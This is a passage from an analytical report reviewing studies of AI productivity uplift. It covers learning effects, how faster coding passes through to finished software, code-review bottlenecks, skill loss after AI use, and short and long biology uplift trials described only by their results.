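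Anthropic acknowledges both forms of selection and describes its result as consistent with learning by doing. The report's groups also differ in ways that matching on the task may not remove. People who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users, and wrote requests that took more years of schooling to understand. People may have learned with experience to bring harder work to Claude, or those with harder work may have signed up earlier.

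### Three explanations for one rising curve

When researchers follow the same people over time, each month of experience also brings a month of progress in the models. If they compare different people on a single date, everyone has access to the same models, but the most experienced users are those who started earliest and kept using the tools. Neither comparison isolates the effect of learning, and a larger sample of the same kind would not fix this.

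The data on METR's returning developers don't show how much of their improvement came from learning. With AI, they first took 1.19 times as long as without it, and later 0.82 times as long, an improvement by a factor of 1.45 (1.19 ÷ 0.82). That factor combines three others: learning, better models, and changes in which people and tasks were in the trial. If withheld tasks hid a tenth of the improvement, the third factor is 0.9, and the first two must multiply to 1.61. Better models could equally account for all of that 1.61 or for a factor of 1.2, which would leave 1.34 for learning. Chance may also account for a good part of the 1.45.

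The studies differ in how far they separate the three causes:

| Study | Change with experience | Are better models ruled out? | Is selection ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | No clear change over 50 hours | Mostly, since developers did most tasks in two months | Partly, when it compares a developer's early and late tasks |
| METR's second trial | From 19% more time to 18% less | No | No, and it probably hides some of the gain |
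| Customer support | Slight growth in the second month, then none | Largely, since later versions gave similar first-month gains | Largely |
| The company that ordered a doubling | From 12% more output to about 46% more | No | Partly, by comparing each developer with their own past |
| *Economic Index* | Success 3 to 5 points higher | Yes | No |

The customer-support study best separates the effect of practice from that of better models, and it offers little evidence that people keep improving with practice after the first month or two. METR's first trial is the next best at separating them, but it is too small to rule out a moderate improvement. In both studies, people used AI for suggestions or for help with fairly short pieces of work. People who delegate to agents must also learn what to hand over and how to check the result. The only long-term records of agent use are those in which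 the effects of learning and better models are hardest to separate.

An employer that only wants to know how much more its programmers will produce next year doesn't need to separate learning from better models. It can use the whole rise if it expects models to keep improving at a similar rate. But output at the company rose from 1.12 times its old level to 1.46, a factor of about 1.3, and a forecaster might multiply the result of a session with today's model by that factor to account for practice. If the forecaster then multiplies again for next year's better models, the forecast will probably count some of the progress in models twice. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model needs only the part of the rise that comes from learning, which could be anything from most of the 1.3 to almost none of it.

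## Do faster tasks lead to more finished work?

The programmers told to double their output opened about twice as many pull requests, but a change doesn't help customers until someone accepts, tests and releases it. Two large studies from 2026 followed software through these later stages, and in both, the amount of finished software rose much less than the amount of code. There is less evidence on other kinds of work, and some of it relies on people's own estimates of the time they save.

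### What 718 firms gained

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms monitor their engineering teams. The August version of their paper covers about 300 million work events, such as code submissions, completed tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It treats agents separately from simpler AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions as a programmer works.

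Because the firms adopted these tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could use staggered difference-in-differences, comparing each adopter with firms that adopted later or never. They find it plausible that the firms would otherwise have developed alike, because buying software involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, and these take much longer at some firms for reasons that have little to do with growth. The argument is reasonable, though firms that approve new tools quickly may also do other things quickly.

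| Change after the firm adopted | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Slight rise, possibly chance | Slight rise, possibly chance |

Of the assistants' effects on coding, only the rise in commits is clearly different from zero. All the figures are averages over whole firms, including engineers who never opened the tool, so they are lower than the gains among engineers who used it.

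The last row comes from Jira, a program teams use to track their tasks. A task counts as finished once its code is running in the company's product. For agents, Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work. If lines of code are a fair measure of how much coding sped up, the pass-through was at most 12 ÷ 30, or 40%, and it may have been close to zero.

Engineers could have finished the same number of tasks and still produced more if each task had become bigger. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and the average prediction did not change. That check would probably miss engineers who did the same job more thoroughly.

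A firm could also use the time it saves to finish the same work with fewer people. After firms adopted agents, total employment did not noticeably change, and Chen and Stratton rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%. A firm that finished the same work with 10% fewer engineers would have raised output per engineer by 11%, and this study could easily have missed a cut of that size.

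### Why Chen and Stratton blame code review

Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version, reports that after agents arrived, review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%, although the average pull request had not grown.

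These figures could explain much of the missing output. Suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month, of which reviewers sent back 13 and passed 87 without changes. With agents, the firm opens 123, and reviewers send back about 31 and pass 92. The number of pull requests has risen 23%, but the number that pass the first review has risen only 6%. Those sent back may well pass later, but each needs another round with the same reviewers.

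In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI changes both how much code engineers write and how good each draft is, and either change can overload reviewers. A firm with too many drafts can add human or automated reviewers. If the drafts are worse, it needs better models, or engineers who check their own work before submitting it. According to Pipeline Mag, firms had tried adding reviewers, and the share of workers doing reviews rose by 14%. Nearly 80% of the firms had also used AI review tools by March 2026, but they used them on only about 11% of pull requests.

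Reviews can take longer because a company has tightened its approval rules, even if the drafts are as good as before. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company began requiring a senior colleague's approval for AI-written code after AI-generated changes caused outages. On one project, only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that person got to the junior engineer's work about once a week. The delay is a real drawback of using AI, but a firm can relax an approval rule faster than anyone can improve a model.

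The longer reviews show that work is piling up at that stage. They don't show how much more a firm would finish if reviews were instant, because something else may then limit output. Jellyfish lists several possible limits, including decisions about what to build, testing, and coordination between teams. Figures from CircleCI, a company that sells automated testing, suggest that testing is one of them. O'Reilly reports that the number of automated build-and-test runs on CircleCI's service rose by 59%. At the median team, however, runs on the main branch, the shared version of a program that teams normally release from, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. CircleCI's totals cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes.

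### The November revision

Chen and Stratton revised their paper in November 2026, with data up to August from 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new estimates for agents. Lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7%, and finished tasks by 13.7%. The increase in finished tasks was borderline statistically significant.

The 13.7% increase in finished tasks is above the August version's 12% limit, but coding had also risen more. Finished tasks grew 31% as much as lines of code (13.7 ÷ 44), which is within the earlier maximum of 40%. The firms finished more work than before, but they did not clearly turn a larger share of their extra code into finished work.

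In the new version, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%. Both the wait for a reviewer and the review itself became nearly 60% longer. Chen and Stratton also estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% while review labour rose by 43.4%. Since the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. If both estimates are right, most of the extra time probably went on waiting and rounds of correction, and little on closer reading.

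Woodruff, a software blogger, had argued days earlier that overloaded reviewers mostly approve changes without reading them, but retracted this after seeing the revision. Bug reports per developer had not risen at these firms. Woodruff acknowledges that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more careful than most. At the company that ordered a doubling, by contrast, people reviewed a smaller share of the code, although *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that the share of changes the company accepted held steady. Adding reviewers is also difficult, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

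### From lines of code to apps that people use

Chen and Stratton looked at whole firms, while in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who never visibly did and had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Using the earlier year made it less likely that the comparison group was also using AI.

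The table gives the estimated change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and interactive agents write and edit code while the developer works with them. The last column adds autonomous agents, which work alone on assigned tasks.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | about +1,600% |
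| Commits | +36% | +109% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | about +30% |

A release is a packaged version of a program for others to use. If commits are the measure of coding, the combined pass-through to releases is 30 ÷ 180, or one sixth. However, the 180% is a sum of separate estimates, not an increase observed in any one developer, and the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022, three years before the others. Pipeline Mag reports higher increases of 240% for commits and 80% for projects, from a version of the study with more than 500,000 developers, but the increase for releases is still 30%.

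Developers tend to take up new tools when they are about to be busy, which could exaggerate the tools' measured gains. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products that contain no AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting 23% rise, some of which may be a real benefit of Docker. Busy periods might therefore account for part of the 109% gain from interactive agents, but probably not most of it.

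The drop from commits to releases may look steeper than it is because the two rows cover different people. A percentage change needs a starting value above zero, so the release figures include only developers who had published releases before. For Claude Code, that left 2,800 of roughly 17,000 adopters. These developers may be more active than the rest. Interactive agents raised commits by only 62% in the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217% in the least active quarter. If the developers who publish releases resemble the most active quarter, it is fairer to compare their 20% gain in releases with a 62% gain in commits than with the overall 109%. The gain in releases would then be about a third of the gain in commits, instead of less than a fifth. When the researchers analysed each activity level separately, the gains still shrank towards the later stages.

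A release can also contain more than it used to, so they looked at whether people used more new software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025's agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and a long decline in new Android apps stopped. But each month's new apps together got no more downloads or ratings in their first three months than those from earlier months had. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes the same mismatch between app releases and downloads.

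Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought users little benefit, partly because the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Total use may also fail to show that apps have improved, since people have limited time to spend on their phones and a better app may simply take users from a worse one. App store data also leave out software that companies write for themselves.

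The researchers fitted their model of production to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, and used it to predict the effects of interactive agents if they also helped only with writing code. The prediction was too low by roughly two-thirds for files, commits and pull requests. This suggests that agents also help directly with some of the later stages, and pass-through could rise as AI takes on more of them.

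### What office workers could change alone

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) comes closest, outside software, to testing whether saved time changes how an organisation works. The six-month trial included more than 6,000 workers at dozens of large firms. A randomly chosen half could use Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to the email, document and meeting programs people already use.

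Workers who used the AI tool spent roughly two to three hours less on email each week and seem to have finished documents somewhat faster, but they did not spend significantly less time in meetings. Dillon and colleagues attribute this difference to whether a worker can make the change alone. One person can decide to skim a summary of a long email thread, but everyone in a weekly meeting has to agree to cancel it.

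The trial assigned Copilot to individuals, so many of a user's colleagues did not have it. If everyone on a team had Copilot, they might skip a meeting and read automatic summaries of each other's progress instead. The trial could not detect such gains, so its result for meetings may understate Copilot's effect when a whole firm adopts it. The trial also measured how people spent their time, not what they produced.

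Danish data come closer to measuring the economic result. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teaching, accounting and software development, and linked their answers to government data on pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving an average of about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Chatbots also created new tasks for about 8% of workers, including some who did not use them. For instance, some teachers had to work out whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework.

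Earnings and recorded hours did not measurably change in any of the 11 occupations. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts the economic effects in Denmark at under 1%. These findings are weak evidence about output, because an employer can keep the whole benefit of faster work without raising anyone's pay, and someone who finishes early may take a longer break. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were in wide use, so they cover chatbot use.

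The same review found gains of about 20–60% in controlled experiments, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally less in studies of ordinary adoption. This pattern is consistent with part of the gain disappearing in real workplaces, but the studies also differ in their tasks, tools and participants, and more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. The difference between the ranges therefore does not measure how much of the gain carries over to real work.

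### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing become the bottleneck.

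A laboratory's backlog can grow even as it finishes more research. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and test eight. With AI it comes up with fourteen and tests ten. Its backlog now grows by four a month instead of two, although it tests 25% more hypotheses. The survey shows that idea generation has sped up more than testing in many laboratories, but not whether testing has sped up at all.

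The seven-hour figure may be unreliable. METR's programmers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and scientists may misjudge their savings too. Google also sells AI to scientists, so it has a reason to want large savings reported. This incentive is less likely to have biased the answers about the backlog, because they would do little to promote Google's tools.

A much smaller study shows how a team can run into such trouble within two hours. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, gave twelve fellow researchers at Microsoft 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. The researchers worked in three teams of four and could use Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked, while a silent observer watched each team.

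All three teams complained that AI produced material faster than they could read and check it. About half an hour in, one team decided to design its experiment without AI. Team members also worked in private chats with the AI, where colleagues could not see what they had asked or assumed. One team received a summary from Claude full of acronyms that the other members did not understand, and another team sat idle waiting for a colleague to choose the data. One participant called AI "a multiplier for personal work, not team work."

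The observers recorded 33 exchanges with AI tools but noted what the team did with the output in only six of them. Sankaran and Banerjee point out that the observers may have been too busy to write it down. No team worked without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the trouble came from the tools and how much from the deadline. Still, the sprint shows that uplift sessions can include coordination. Researchers could randomly assign teams to work with or without AI, then compare their finished papers.

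### Whether it is too early to judge

The main objection to these results is that the firms are early in a J-curve, having barely begun to reorganise. Quartz (2026) adds a simpler reason for delay: code can ship weeks or months after someone writes it, and autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. Demirer and colleagues did find that releases rose gradually after adoption, while commits jumped at once. Their estimates cover roughly the fifth to the seventh month, late enough for a delay of a few weeks to have passed but too early for a firm to have rebuilt its procedures.

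Successive versions of the Harvard study somewhat support this view. In January, Jellyfish reported no significant increase in finished features, and by November the estimated increase in finished tasks was 13.7%. Firms may be slowly learning to finish more. But they were also writing more code with newer models, so finished work could have risen even if firms handled that code no better than before.

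Chen and Stratton also used their model to project the next five years, as Woodruff describes. If reviewing stays as fast as it is now, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If reviewing speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The projection isn't evidence that review is the constraint, because the model assumes it. But it shows how much a long-range forecast depends on the speed of review, which no session with a single programmer measures.

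Firms that reorganise may also do it badly. Sankaran and Banerjee describe an experiment by Farach and colleagues with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some worked in pairs, talked through a document aloud and then had Copilot draft it from the transcript. Their documents scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale, though problems with timing and dropout make the cause uncertain. More encouragingly, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that open-source developers who adopted AI moved some of their time from project management to coding. Traditional companies often reorganised little, even when individuals became more productive.

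### Whether the counts miss better work

Another objection is that a count of finished tasks misses improvements in quality. Engineers might use the time they save to test more thoroughly or to repair old code, and Jellyfish suggests that both happen. Customers should then find fewer bugs. In the November revision, bug reports per developer fell very slightly, and the drop could be due to chance. A large gain in quality is therefore unlikely at these firms, unless it is one that bug reports don't capture, such as code that is easier to change later.

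A large hidden loss is also unlikely. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones in popular projects. The agents' code needed no more follow-up work per line than human code and showed signs of security problems no more often. The odds that developers later undid a change were half as high for the best agent as for humans, and 1.3 times as high for the worst. People may have given the agents easier, better-defined tasks, which would make all of the agents look better than they are.

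This is consistent with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviewers send back more pull requests. Reviewers check code before it goes into a product, so the final code can be as good as before even if the first drafts are worse. In that case, the reviewers are maintaining the quality by spending more time on review. If a firm cut reviewing to raise its output, quality might fall.

### Large rewrites in days or months

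Some projects in 2026 turned very fast coding into finished software. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated about 535,000 lines of the Bun project into the programming language Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer did most of the directing, a team helped, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

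If that estimate is right, GitHub finished between three and seven times as fast, and a single programmer's added speed led to more finished software. Rewrites suit AI unusually well. The old program already shows what the new one has to do, so nobody needs to meet about which features to build. Automated tests can compare the two programs thousands of times a day, replacing much of the human review. With one person in charge, few decisions have to wait for anyone else.

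These cases show that high pass-through is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. Engineers are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than about one they abandoned. Nobody rebuilt the same software by hand for comparison, and people's estimates of how long a job would have taken are often wrong. A rewrite also gives customers few new features at first. Some firms would never have paid a team for two years to do one, so the result may be worth much less than the cost of the labour that AI replaced.

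### When the gain survives

Pass-through is highest where the person who does the work can also judge it and put it to use. A worker can get through email faster without anyone's permission, and an engineer with a good set of tests can find most mistakes without asking a colleague. Pass-through is lower where the result has to go through a few people who understand it, as with changes to a large program that only two or three engineers know well. It can fall to zero if nobody wants more of the product. For example, writing an app faster adds nothing to the finished output that users value if no one downloads it.

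Pass-through also depends on the size of the gain, so a single figure, such as the one third from the software studies, can't be applied to every session. In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, a threefold speed-up in writing code had a pass-through of one eighth. If AI makes the writing only 1.5 times as fast, total output rises by 11%, a pass-through of more than a fifth. A pass-through estimated with today's tools would therefore be too high for much faster ones, unless the other steps speed up as well.

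The choice of tasks makes the problem worse. Sessions tend to use tasks that one person can finish alone and a computer can score, such as writing the web server in the Copilot experiment. The rewrites went so well because they shared these features, so a session's result should carry over best to similar work and worst to work that many people have to agree on.

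## Does relying on AI weaken the skills it is compared with?

People may get worse at working unaided once AI does most of the work. The practice argument doesn't account for this, because it treats the time a task takes without AI as fixed.

Skill loss could distort a forecast in two ways. People need to understand the work to direct an AI system and check its output, so users who lose that knowledge may accept more mistakes or take longer to find them. The real gain from AI then shrinks, and an early session will have overstated it. Users may also become slower at working without AI, which raises the measured speed-up even though they produce no more than before.

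### A higher ratio with no extra output

Suppose a task takes a programmer 120 minutes without AI and 75 with it, a speed-up of 1.6. After two years of giving such tasks to AI, the programmer needs 150 minutes without it and still 75 with it. The speed-up measured in a new session would be 2.0, but the programmer would still finish 6.4 tasks in an eight-hour day with AI.

The whole increase comes from the programmer's decline, but someone comparing the two sessions might attribute it to practice or a better model. The 2.0 figure correctly describes how much the programmer would lose if the AI stopped working. It overstates the gain over what the programmer produced before AI arrived, because output with AI is still 1.6 times that amount.

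If the programmer also gets worse at checking, the time per task with AI might rise to 90 minutes. A session would then measure a speedup of 150 ÷ 90, or 1.67, slightly more than at the start. But output would drop to 5.3 tasks a day, 1.33 times the programmer's output before AI.

Unaided performance can also improve with AI use, as it did for the customer-support workers who learned from their tool's suggestions and stayed faster during outages. A comparison between two models, such as METR's pilot, largely avoids the problem of changing unaided skill because nobody in it works unaided. Trials that include unaided work may miss the largest declines, since some developers now refuse to work without AI.

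### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

Colonoscopy may be a real case of AI weakening doctors' skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera for cancers and adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study covers roughly three months before the AI was introduced and three months after.

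| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

Someone who compared only the last two rows would conclude that AI improved doctors' performance by 13% (25.3 ÷ 22.4). But doctors using AI did 11% worse than they had done alone in the first row, though this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of the gains in earlier randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may have come from a similar decline among the unaided doctors. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replied that this is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had been using AI.

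The last row also gives reason for doubt. If AI helps doctors while it is on, the rate with AI should not have fallen below the old rate without it unless something else changed. Workload is one possible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study has no data on how long they looked. The patients also differed somewhat, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

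*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. For less experienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, and their growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

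Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, so any decline may disappear once people stop using AI. A temporary decline would still distort an uplift session that makes half of a group of regular AI users work unaided, because it would test them while their skills were reduced. But there is little evidence that this happens to doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

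### Chinese students over 30 months

The largest long study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), concerns people who are still acquiring their skills. It uses records of 26,811 secondary-school students in one county in central China and a difference-in-differences design to compare students who began using AI at different times with students who had not started by June 2025.

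After six months or more, AI users' homework scores were 18% higher, and an average assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64. A session that used the homework as its task would have recorded a 1.4-fold speed-up and better work. On monthly exams taken without AI, however, the same students scored 20% lower than they otherwise would have.

Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores fell by 24% on high school entrance exams and by 18% on college entrance exams. Across all users, scores fell by about 7%. The exams cover several years of material, much of which recent users had learned before they started using AI. Few students used AI in 2023, so the two-year figures come from a small group of early adopters.

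Most of the loss seems to come from skipped practice. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework faster than the quickest non-users. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5% on monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%.

The students chose whether to use AI and reported their own starting dates, so someone losing interest in school might have started using AI and also done worse in exams. Strömberg and colleagues respond that non-users' average scores almost never fell by 20% within six months, and that users and non-users had followed nearly identical paths before the users started. The size of the effect is still surprising, because the homework time saved was only 5–6% of weekly study time. The researchers suspect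 that students also used AI for other schoolwork, and that missing this practice made later lessons harder to follow.

The exam losses in China were small in the first month and grew for about six months, so the researchers argue that short studies underestimate the harm. Maths scores there fell by 22% after six months or more, but a short experiment the researchers cite found a fairly similar drop. Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish students an AI tool that could answer their maths questions, and scores on an exam without AI fell by 17% within the same 90-minute session. The Turkish tool already contained the homework questions, whereas the Chinese students had to work out how to get answers from general chatbots. The settings differed so much that the similar results could be a coincidence.

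The loss may also be shrinking as people adapt. Students who had used AI for five months scored about 25% lower in early 2023, but only 16% lower in June 2025.

### Two experiments that are short sessions themselves

The best-designed experiments on skill loss lasted about an hour or less, so, like other short sessions, they may not show what happens later.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% difference, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

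The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time, minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
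| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who had AI write everything finished somewhat faster than the control group, which averaged 23 minutes, but they learned little. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those with high scores may already have been more interested in learning.

The groups with and without AI differed most on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check what an AI system has written. The experiment therefore supports the worry that the real gain could shrink, at least for people learning something new. It did not test whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin note that skills normally take months or years to form, and a developer who scored badly after an hour might catch up within a week of real work. But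 if many newcomers never catch up, average unaided skill will fall as they replace older colleagues, even if no individual gets worse.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants could use a chatbot while solving problems for about ten minutes, then lost it without warning and had to solve three more alone. Others worked without AI throughout.

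| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved by those who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 73% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first version probably exaggerated the effect. It excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers instead excluded people based on a test taken without AI, the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. The loss was concentrated among the 61% who said they had used AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints.

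Ten minutes is too short for adults to forget fractions, but the AI users had missed some practice and may also have stopped trying. In the first and third experiments, they skipped significantly more of the final problems than the control group. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so people at work may persist longer. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects could build up over months or years, but their experiments cannot show whether the effects build up or wear off.

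Even a brief effect could matter in sessions where the same people work first with AI and then without it. If losing the AI makes them give up sooner, the unaided results will be worse than usual and the AI will look more useful than it is. METR's first trial also switched developers between the two conditions from task to task, yet they were slower with AI.

### Developers who kept up their effort

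Working developers show less sign of decline. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers on 103 software projects before and after coding agents were introduced, and compared them with 228 developers on projects without agents. Coding effort stayed stable and developers tested somewhat more, which suggests they were not leaving the work to agents. Their descriptions of proposed changes became 76.8% longer, although agents may have written some of that text.

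Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened on projects without agents. A study without that comparison group might have blamed the agents for the change. *Evolving with AI* (2026) analysed two years of activity records from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote and edited more. Those surveyed reported being more productive but noticed little other change in how they worked, so asking people whether their skills have declined may not reveal much.

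These results weaken the idea that developers stop making an effort once they have agents. They provide little evidence about whether the baseline is falling, because neither study tested how well developers work without AI. A programmer could write just as much code as before and still need 150 minutes to do a task unaided that once took 120.

### When losing a skill does no harm

One reply is that losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Few people regret being slower at long division since calculators arrived, and maintaining an obsolete skill takes time that could go to learning a useful one. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 331 Microsoft developers described what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37% described work previously beyond their reach, and about 12% described new kinds of work such as building and directing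 agents. These are self-reports, but they suggest that testing only old skills would miss part of what developers gain.

The reply is strongest for details such as the exact wording of a command, which an AI system can supply and a computer can check. It is weaker where people need the old skill to judge the AI's work, such as when finding bugs in code. Liu and colleagues make the related point that a calculator can handle fractions, but students who never master them will struggle with algebra.

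A loss of unaided skill distorts the measurement even when it does no harm. If the programmer in the example never has to work without AI again, the extra 30 minutes don't matter, but a session that compares AI with unaided work will still yield a speedup of 2.0 instead of 1.6. To correct for this, a forecaster would need to know how much slower experienced programmers become at unaided work after a year or two with agents, and none of these studies measured that.

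## Biology trials lasting hours and trials lasting weeks

The evidence on programmers mostly compares short studies of one kind of work with long studies of another. Biology allows a closer comparison, because AI companies and governments have paid for both short and long trials to find out whether AI could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. In short tests, AI greatly improved novices' written work. When novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, about as many completed the main tasks without AI as with it.

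### Written plans and test questions

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. People using Claude 4 models scored much higher, and their plans contained far fewer critical errors. Each group had only 8 to 10 members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). It listed no such trial for six other developers. A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models.

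Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, with PhD biologists instead of novices. Each had 16 hours to write a protocol, or set of detailed instructions, for a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders checked for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for the older Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the still older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group may have done better than the Opus 4.6 group because its members could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, or by chance, since each group had ten people. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and Anthropic warned that there is a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

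*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 57 novices worked on hard biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one task each, either with AI or with only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, and people did better with it on seven of the eight sets of tests.

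The success rate rose by a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they grow faster than the success rate.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

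### Short trials in a laboratory

Results from short laboratory trials are less clear. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and saw no sign that Claude helped. The tasks were fairly basic, and the people without AI did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to improve the results.

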